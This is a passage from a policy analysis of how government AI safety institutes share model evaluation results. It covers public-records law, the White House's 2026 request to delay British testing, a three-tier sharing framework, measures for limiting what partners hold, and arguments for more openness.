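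Companies in other industries have complained openly about public-records laws. Around 2000, infrastructure operators told Congress that FOIA discouraged them from reporting weaknesses in their systems to the government. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 then gave such information its own exemption. If FOIA were a major obstacle to AI testing, developers would have good reason to make the same complaint.

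Still, their silence is fairly weak evidence. "Confidentiality" in a testing agreement can cover disclosure through a records request as well as a leak, and the public cannot read most of the agreements. Several CAISI bills contain FOIA exemptions, so some members of Congress evidently think the risk is worth addressing. Pistillo and Stix, whose organisation tests models for developers, listed exemption from FOIA among the advantages of classifying sensitive results.

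In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to exchange information about weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities. These companies compete directly, but they accept the arrangement because recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes. A government cannot fully promise the same, because anyone who obtains a record under FOIA can use it for any purpose, including developing a rival product. The Forum is now exploring how to share information with governments, so public-records law may soon matter more to its members.

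Public-records law is therefore probably a minor reason that developers are cautious about letting AISI or CAISI test a model. It may be a bigger reason for their caution about sending the results to other governments, since a developer often has no agreement with the recipient. The published evidence does not support a more exact estimate.

### The White House's request to delay British testing

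In autumn 2026 the US government itself hindered sharing. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in early September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI, which raised fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers so that it could first make sure US systems were secure, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026).

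*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter explanation for putting the American review first: "Because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined British testing. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

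This dispute was about access to models, which comes before any sharing of results. The White House wanted time to secure American systems before anyone in the British government used the models, so a stronger British secrecy law would not have resolved the dispute.

### A proposal for what to share

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposed two questions for the two institutes to ask when deciding which kinds of information to send to the rest of the international network. The first is whether the information could include proprietary material or sensitive research. The second is whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or increase national-security risks.

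If the answer to both is no, the institutes should share it with the whole network. If either answer is yes, they should keep it from the network for now, though they might give it to a trusted ally. If an answer is unclear and neither is yes, they should decide case by case. This produces three categories:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Evaluation standards and software, definitions of AI incidents, lessons about running an institute |
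| "Gray Area" | Results of pre-release tests, if shared after release; results of later tests; detailed testing methods; forecasts of what models will be able to do |
| "High Trust" | Results of pre-release tests, if shared before release; access to unreleased models; model weights; reports on cyber incidents at developers |

The results of a pre-release test therefore change category when the model launches. Before launch, a leak could help a competitor or a rival state, and the developer might stop trusting the institute. These risks are lower after launch, but Thurnherr still does not recommend sharing the results automatically, because a developer might object if an institute sent them abroad without permission. Detailed results would do the most to build trust between institutes and a common view of what current models can do, but they are also the most likely to upset the developer.

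The proposal assumes that testing is voluntary. Thurnherr acknowledges that good relations with developers would matter less if the institutes could require them to provide information. The EU AI Office already has that power over general-purpose models, so it has less reason to fear that developers will stop cooperating.

The two questions cover leaks but not whether the recipient could lawfully refuse a records request. For example, after a launch, an unclassified AISI finding about pathogens would probably be in the grey area whichever country received it, but Canada could protect it much better than the United States could. The institutes could easily add a third question about the recipient's public-records law.

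### Ways to limit what a partner holds

Institutes and researchers have suggested several ways to share something useful without handing over a full report:

| Measure | Main cost | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Summary instead of transcripts | Partners can't check the institute's judgement | Developers' launch documents summarise AISI's findings |
| Waiting until release | Partners can't prepare for a dangerous model | The US and UK institutes published their o1 results when the model came out |
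| View-only access | Partners can't rerun the analysis on their own computers | No public example of one institute giving another this access |
| Marking who may receive a document | Officials still need an exemption to withhold it | AISI probably marks developers' information |
| Joint tests on available models | The results reveal little about unreleased models | The network has run such tests since 2024 |
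| Classification | Few people can read the results | The US process for measuring hacking abilities; no public example of an exchange between institutes |

Summaries are common, though the developer often publishes them. OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Partner governments can read these documents without having to keep anything confidential, but the developer decides which findings to include and how to describe them.

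Intelligence agencies have a version called a "tearline", which leaves this choice to the government. It is the part of a secret report that an agency can share more widely because it gives the substance without the sensitive sources and methods. Pistillo and Stix suggested that AI institutes do something similar. A one-page summary of an AISI report would be a tearline.

Waiting until release to share results works well for commercial secrets that lose their value at launch. But if the model can find flaws in software that hospitals and power companies use, partner governments need the results earlier so they can fix those flaws before the public gets the model. Close allies have shared results faster. AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch in 2024 and gave the results to the American institute under a memorandum of understanding. AISI also has partnerships with Canada and Singapore,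 but it is not publicly known whether they have received similar results.

View-only access resembles the way institutes often test models, on the developer's computers. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have offered to host would work similarly. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported that a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had set conditions for these arrangements. View-only access could be harder to use for sharing between institutes, because visiting specialists may need their own software to make sense of thousands of transcripts.

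Markings are the easiest measure to adopt. In late 2024 Pistillo and Stix thought AISI most likely labelled developers' information "official-sensitive-commercial". American officials can write "REL TO" on a document, followed by the countries that may receive it, and Pistillo and Stix imagined a "REL TO AISI" label for institutes. Such labels should prevent some mistakes, such as forwarding a report to the wrong partner.

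A marking is much less useful against a records request. Pistillo and Stix suggested using the US label "controlled unclassified information" for some sensitive results, but under the 2010 executive order that created it, the label has no bearing on whether a law requires disclosure. An American agency might argue that a British marking shows AISI kept control of the report, and that its own copy is therefore not an agency record. Courts have accepted this kind of argument mainly for papers that belong to Congress, so CAISI should not count on it.

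Joint tests on publicly available models avoid most of these problems. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the network's first exercise, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download. They tested its general knowledge, use of several languages and tendency to make things up when answering from a given text. They found that small differences in method could change the scores. A second exercise tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages.

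These exercises help institutes understand each other's results, but Kenya and Japan do not learn from them what an unreleased American model can do. The same is true of AISI and CAISI's test of Kimi K3, although it covered more dangerous abilities.

Classification gives the strongest protection. Pistillo and Stix proposed security clearances for selected developer employees so that institutes could still discuss classified findings with them. Clearances can take months, so this would help more with later models than with an urgent problem.

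### The case for more openness

The main argument for publishing more is that it lets outsiders check the results. Londoño (2026) writes in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, that an evaluation is meant to give the public a second opinion on a company's safety claims. People can't rely on that opinion if they don't know who did the testing or what criteria they used, and they may suspect that a company passed because of its political connections. The concern about political influence has since grown, as CAISI staff now report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News.

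Londoño accepts that the government should keep some details secret if they would help an attacker, but sees no reason to hide the evaluation criteria or the definition of a covered model. Officials could reply that a developer who knows the exact threshold might be able to stay just below it. That is a reason to withhold some numbers, but hardly the whole framework.

Secrecy can also distort competition. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House previewed its framework with selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. The coalition that asked for the framework to be published argued that this entrenches the biggest companies. In this case, secrecy may give some companies the kind of unfair advantage that developers usually say it prevents.

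In October 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, called for CAISI, the Department of Energy and its laboratories to be able to test models independently, and for qualified third parties to test them too, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. With more testers, one could catch a problem that another missed or buried, even if the public never saw the transcripts.

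Sharing could also save work, including for developers. In *Safer together*, a 2024 article, the think tank The Future Society suggested that institutes recognise each other's evaluations so that companies do not have to repeat the same tests in every country. Adan and colleagues added that sharing would keep institutes informed even if they could not access the models. But they warned that companies might be less willing to sign voluntary agreements if they knew the results would be shared more widely.

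Some duplication is useful. Thurnherr argues that several institutes should check some results, because relying on one set of methods could leave them all with the same blind spots. The Future Society also warned that political changes could end cooperation between institutes. The White House's request in September 2026 was an example of this risk, because it would also have affected any government that relied on AISI to test new American models.

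Much of this disagreement is about which audiences need which material. The public can judge whether a testing system is fair if it can see the criteria, the main findings and a record of what the developer did about those findings. Only specialists need the transcripts, and a partner institute can read them in confidence. Developers' fears about rivals and attackers are a much stronger argument against publishing transcripts than against publishing criteria.

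### Trade secrets and embarrassment

Critics also suspect that companies and officials use secrecy to hide things that merely look bad. Hale (2026) reports in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that Protect Democracy alleged in its lawsuit that the secret US framework could conceal manipulation and corruption. That possibility is not evidence that either has happened, and the withheld records may show no wrongdoing.

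A person familiar with developers' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that information developers consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. For example, a rival could use a detailed description of a safeguard to copy it, but a reader may need the same description to understand why the safeguard failed.

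Developers publish some unflattering results, such as vulnerabilities AISI found in their models. But they choose what to publish, and they can wait to disclose a problem until they have fixed it.

One way to tell the two motives apart is to ask whether a passage would help a rival build something or would only help customers and voters judge the product. Someone independent has to read the passage to apply this test. Under public-records laws, judges in the United States and the EU can inspect withheld documents, as can Britain's Information Commissioner. An agreement between a developer and a private evaluator provides no independent reader unless the two sides appoint one. Anthropic and OpenAI could appoint one for their embedded evaluators, for instance by letting a mediator compare the full and redacted versions of each report.
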